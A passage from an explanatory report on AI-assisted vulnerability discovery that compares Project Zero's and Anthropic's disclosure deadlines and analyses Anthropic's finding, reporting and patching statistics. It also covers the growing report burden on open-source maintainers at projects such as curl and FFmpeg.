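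The maintainers may accept the report, dispute it, say they already knew about the vulnerability, or never reply. If they accept it, they write or adapt a patch, release it, and often publish an advisory. The finder publishes the technical details once the disclosure period ends.

Until then, outsiders can't check what a company says its agents have found. Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a hash of each finding, a short code computed from the finding's details. Nobody can work out the details from the hash, but changing one word of them would change the hash. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can confirm that they match. A match shows that Anthropic recorded the finding, but it doesn't show that the finding is correct. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard had 7,349 such entries on 2 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

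### How long a flaw stays private

A disclosure deadline gives the vendor (the company or project responsible for the software) a reason to hurry, and it means that users eventually hear about a flaw that nobody has fixed. Google Project Zero and Anthropic have both allowed 90 days, but in November 2026, three days apart, both announced shorter periods. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) sets out Project Zero's rules. Anthropic sets out its own in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) and *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

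| | Google Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 90 days | 90 days |
| Next | 60 days from 2 February 2027, 30 days from 3 January 2028 | For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, 30 days if high or critical and 45 days if not |
| If the fix is early | Publishes on the same date anyway | Usually publishes full details 30 days after the fix |
| If the fix is late | Publishes anyway, with rare exceptions | May give 14 more days if the maintainers are making progress |
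| If attackers already use the flaw | Follows a separate Google policy | Aims for 7 days, and may give 7 more |

Suppose the picture viewer's maintainers receive a high-severity report in March 2027 and release a fix on day 20. Project Zero would publish the details on day 60 and Anthropic on about day 50. Without a fix, Project Zero would still publish on day 60, but Anthropic's deadline would fall on day 30, or day 44 with an extension. From January 2028, Project Zero would publish on day 30 with or without a fix.

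Both organisations argue that keeping a flaw secret now protects users for less time, because if one model can find it, someone else is increasingly likely to find it too. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscoveries but gives no figures.

Silvanovich and Anthropic disagree about when to publish the details of a fixed flaw. Silvanovich argues that attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details only creates a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic still waits, to give users time to install the fix. The speed of the PaperCut exploits supports Silvanovich's argument as it applies to capable attackers. But full details would save less capable attackers work, and Anthropic can publish early if defenders need the details to stop an attack, so waiting seems to do little harm.

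For now, Project Zero's new rule keeps the details of some flaws secret for longer. Under the previous rule, the *90+30 policy*, if a flaw was fixed on day 47, the team published its details on day 77. It now waits until day 90.

The new rule also saves the team work. Silvanovich says that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year, and that it often had to contact a vendor repeatedly to agree on whether a flaw was fixed. The team will still track fixes, but the publication date no longer depends on them, so software can apply the rule.

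Anthropic's policy requires more judgement from its staff, who have to rate severity, consider extensions and agree on a pace with maintainers before sending one project a large number of findings. Anthropic has already fallen behind its own deadline. In November it acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity flaws were still unpublished more than 90 days after it reported them, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days.

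Shorter deadlines may also do harm. Vendors warned Project Zero that an abrupt change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. They also said it could push staff to fix flaws that have a deadline before more serious flaws that don't, or lead some vendors to stop trying to meet the deadline. Project Zero is phasing in its change for these reasons. It ignores a flaw's severity when it sets the deadline because it reasons that severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find the flaw.

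The existing record suggests that fixing flaws within 30 days will be difficult. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) is a running list of the team's reports. By 3 November 2026, it showed fix times for 57 of that year's flaws. Vendors had fixed 19 of these within 30 days and 36 within 60. Another 28 flaws had gone unfixed for more than 30 days. Six of them had passed the 90-day deadline, including five in Android or Pixel, Google's own products.

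These figures come from vendors who had 90 days, and some would presumably have worked faster with less time. Deadlines seem to work. Project Zero (2019), in an FAQ with figures up to July 2025, says vendors had met the deadline for 95.5% of the flaws the team had ever reported.

Project Zero publishes the list partly to warn companies that ship other people's code. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team names the vendor and the product but gives no technical details. A phone maker that includes the picture viewer on its phones then knows to expect a fix. Willis (2025) says Big Sleep would try the same practice. Silvanovich's announcement doesn't mention Big Sleep, so it is unclear whether the shorter deadlines will apply to the agent's findings.

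Anthropic's new deadlines don't apply to findings no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner. A maintainer who agrees to receive unreviewed reports therefore doesn't have to sort the real flaws from the false alarms before a 30-day deadline.

### What happened to Anthropic's 37,966 candidates

Anthropic publishes more about what happens to its findings than any other company discussed so far. Its dashboard for 2 November 2026 covers a year of searches with Claude models. The percentages below are calculated from its counts.

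| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported after outside review | 1,862 | 31.0% of those confirmed |
| Reported without outside review | 3,225 | 8.5% of candidates |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by a maintainer | 3,635 | 71.5% of reports |
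| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of reports |

Anthropic had reported 31% of the 6,009 flaws that the firms confirmed. Dividing all 5,087 reports by the confirmed flaws would give 85%, but 3,225 of those reports went directly to maintainers without the firms' check. Some of those maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. Anthropic warns that the unchecked reports may contain false positives.

That leaves up to 4,147 confirmed flaws that Anthropic had not reported. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report every flaw it has confirmed. But some of the 4,147 probably need no report, because the firms also count a flaw as real if someone else has already reported it.

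The 94.2% applies only to the candidates the firms reviewed, not to Claude's accuracy in general. Those candidates were not a random sample, because Anthropic gives priority to the most serious ones. The firms' count of real flaws also includes some that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because an attacker could not normally reach the code. The other 31,590 candidates may well include a larger share of false alarms, since a candidate can be as little as a crash or a hypothesis.

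An acknowledgement means only that a maintainer replied. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, whether or not they replied, so the 629 patched flaws can include some that are not among the 3,635 acknowledged ones. Anthropic may also miss some fixes.

A short delay between report and patch can't account for most of the gap, though some of the 5,087 reports were only days old. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the counts for 22 May to a security mailing list. Anthropic had by then reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. Even if all 629 patches in the November count had been for flaws on the May list, maintainers would have patched only 39% of that list after more than five months. Duplicates in the May count could raise that share somewhat.

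The backlog of reported flaws without a known patch also roughly tripled between the two dates, from 1,499 to 4,458. The number of reports rose by 3,491 and the number of patches by 532, so Anthropic sent between six and seven new reports for every new patch.

The 5,087 reports average seven or eight per project in a year across 680 projects, but some projects received far more than others. The encryption library wolfSSL has 13 of the public CVE records (entries in the main catalogue of known vulnerabilities) from Anthropic's programme. Projects also receive reports from many senders other than Anthropic.

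### What the maintainers say

In March 2026, Christopher Robinson, the chief technology officer of OpenSSF, told Axios that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week, but that some projects now received hundreds at once (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026). Many of the senders couldn't answer a maintainer's questions about the flaw they had reported, which suggested to Robinson that AI had found it for them.

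The curl project has documented the change in the most detail. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, complained throughout 2025 about AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist, and the project shut its bug bounty on 1 February 2026. But he said at the FOSDEM conference that winter that language models could find flaws other tools had missed (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*).

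In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that "[t]he slop situation is not a problem anymore." Almost every report still used AI, but the reports were now good. Stenberg dates the change to March, when curl resumed taking reports through HackerOne, a bug-reporting platform, after trying GitHub. In *Open source was not ready for AI-speed contributions*, Frenck credits the end of the bounty with reducing the worst reports. Models were improving at the same time, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

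The workload at curl grew even as the reports improved. In a May post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg says curl was getting more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. The reports were long, detailed and mostly credible, so the team had to read them carefully. Stenberg was working more than ever, and Stenberg's wife had raised concerns about the hours for the first time.

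A report can be accurate about the code and still exaggerate the danger. Stenberg (2026) reviewed a batch of 45 AI findings about curl. Five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one was so wrong that its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described. The AI was right that a finding was a real bug 91% of the time, but right that it was a vulnerability only 11% of the time. Anthropic's 94.2% figure comes from security firms, not maintainers, so a project that applies curl's standards might accept far fewer of the same findings.

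After a project ends its bounty, people who report flaws can still get credit, since CVE records traditionally name them. Neil (2026), another open-source maintainer, says all the project's recent security reports were obviously AI-generated, and wonders whether the senders care about the fix or just want the credit. The project now judges severity more strictly and sometimes declines to issue a CVE notice for a minor flaw. This may discourage people who only want credit, but users also hear about fewer minor flaws.

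FFmpeg's maintainers, by contrast, complained that Google sent valid reports without patches. Many finders now attach a patch. Anthropic includes a candidate patch where it can, labels it as AI-written, and offers to help the maintainer turn it into a proper fix. Including patches addresses FFmpeg's complaint, but a maintainer still has to review each one.

### Sending maintainers what they can handle

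The Codename MDASH pilot cut thousands of raw findings to 99 reports before maintainers saw them. *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes MDASH as a Microsoft tool that uses teams of AI agents to find flaws and test whether attackers could exploit them. The reports went to AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. Together, these projects are downloaded more than 20 billion times a month, 商傳媒 reports.

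The maintainers had fixed 56% of the MDASH flaws by mid-November, compared with 12% of Anthropic's reports. The MDASH projects received more than twice as many reports each, about 16 on average, so the number of reports doesn't explain the difference. Each MDASH report had passed a human check and included a proposed fix, which probably helped. But the six projects belonged to a GitHub programme that funds open-source security, and the two sets of reports may have been waiting for different lengths of time. Six projects are too few to separate these effects.

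At two days per project, the human checking took 12 days in all. That is about an hour per report if one of Microsoft's seven researchers worked on each project, or nearly seven hours if all seven worked together. Either way, Microsoft's staff did work that the maintainers would otherwise have had to do.

Patch the Planet, the OpenAI and Trail of Bits project, goes further by giving each selected project a week of one Trail of Bits engineer's time, including work on patches. By July it had more than 30 participants, according to Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026). Trail of Bits wants to find and fix flaws before other people's AI reports arrive, and it also looks for ways to reduce maintainers' work in the long run.

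Curl's 45 findings show that working out what a project's maintainers consider a vulnerability is a real problem. An engineer can learn this by spending a week with the project, but doing so for each of the 680 projects that Anthropic has sent reports to would take one engineer 13 years.

OpenSSF has a group on cyber reasoning systems and now hosts the OSS-CRS framework. Maintainers who run it can set the pace of the search themselves rather than leave it to outsiders, but somebody still has to read the results. OpenSSF also published a free guide in October that covers removing duplicates, validation and triage. It advises developers to find and confirm flaws in separate steps, because an agent that does both at once often reasons its way to dismissing real ones.

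Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations and a new fund of $35 million in Claude credits. Donations can pay people to review and fix code. Organisations can use credits to have a model sort reports or draft patches, but also to run more scans, which would produce more reports.

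### Where findings wait longest

Anthropic calls independent human triage and review "the rate limiting step" on the number of vulnerabilities it discloses. Its figures support this for the stages before a report goes out. On 2 November, 28,365 candidates had not gone to a reviewer or directly to a maintainer. The ImageMagick maintainer estimates that a security report takes 30 minutes to an hour to read. At that rate, one person working full time would need seven to 15 years to read them all, and longer to reproduce the flaws.

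But it is easier for a company to buy more of this kind of review than for a project to add trusted maintainers. Fifteen people could do the reading in a year, and they would not have to belong to the projects, as Anthropic's use of outside firms shows.

Anthropic's direct reports are a partial test of what happens without outside review. They make up 63% of all its reports, so skipping the outside firms let it send many more. The number of patches did not rise as fast, and the backlog moved from Anthropic to the maintainers. The published totals don't show how many of the 629 patches were for reviewed flaws. If maintainers fix a much larger share of reviewed flaws than of unreviewed ones, review saves more work than it takes.

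Maintainers' time therefore looks like the tighter limit. A Netty maintainer in the MDASH pilot said that finding vulnerabilities was no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depended entirely on maintainers' limited time. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* had already described patching as the bottleneck in May. Maintainers spend much of that time on a kind of human review, since they have to understand reports and judge patches. Anthropic is right that people are the limit, but hiring more outside reviewers would mostly lengthen the maintainers' queue unless those reviewers also helped with the fixes.

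Release schedules cause delays that have little to do with review. In Project Zero's list, Apple fixed eight flaws on 26 October, although the team had reported them on four different dates. Oracle fixed five on 15 September and Samsung five on 6 October. These batched fixes were probably waiting for planned releases. By contrast, the volunteers behind FreeType, a font library, fixed four flaws, each within four days.

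A project can change its release schedule for a serious flaw. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) says that curl brought its October release forward by a few weeks after one report, and planned to fix 21 less serious vulnerabilities at the same time. But each extra release means more work for the maintainers and for everyone who has to install it.

The last delay, before a fix reaches users, is the hardest to measure. Project Zero tries to record when the first user's device received each fix, but has a date for only 11 of the 57 flaws. Anthropic likewise warns that its count of patched flaws doesn't measure how many people have installed the patches.
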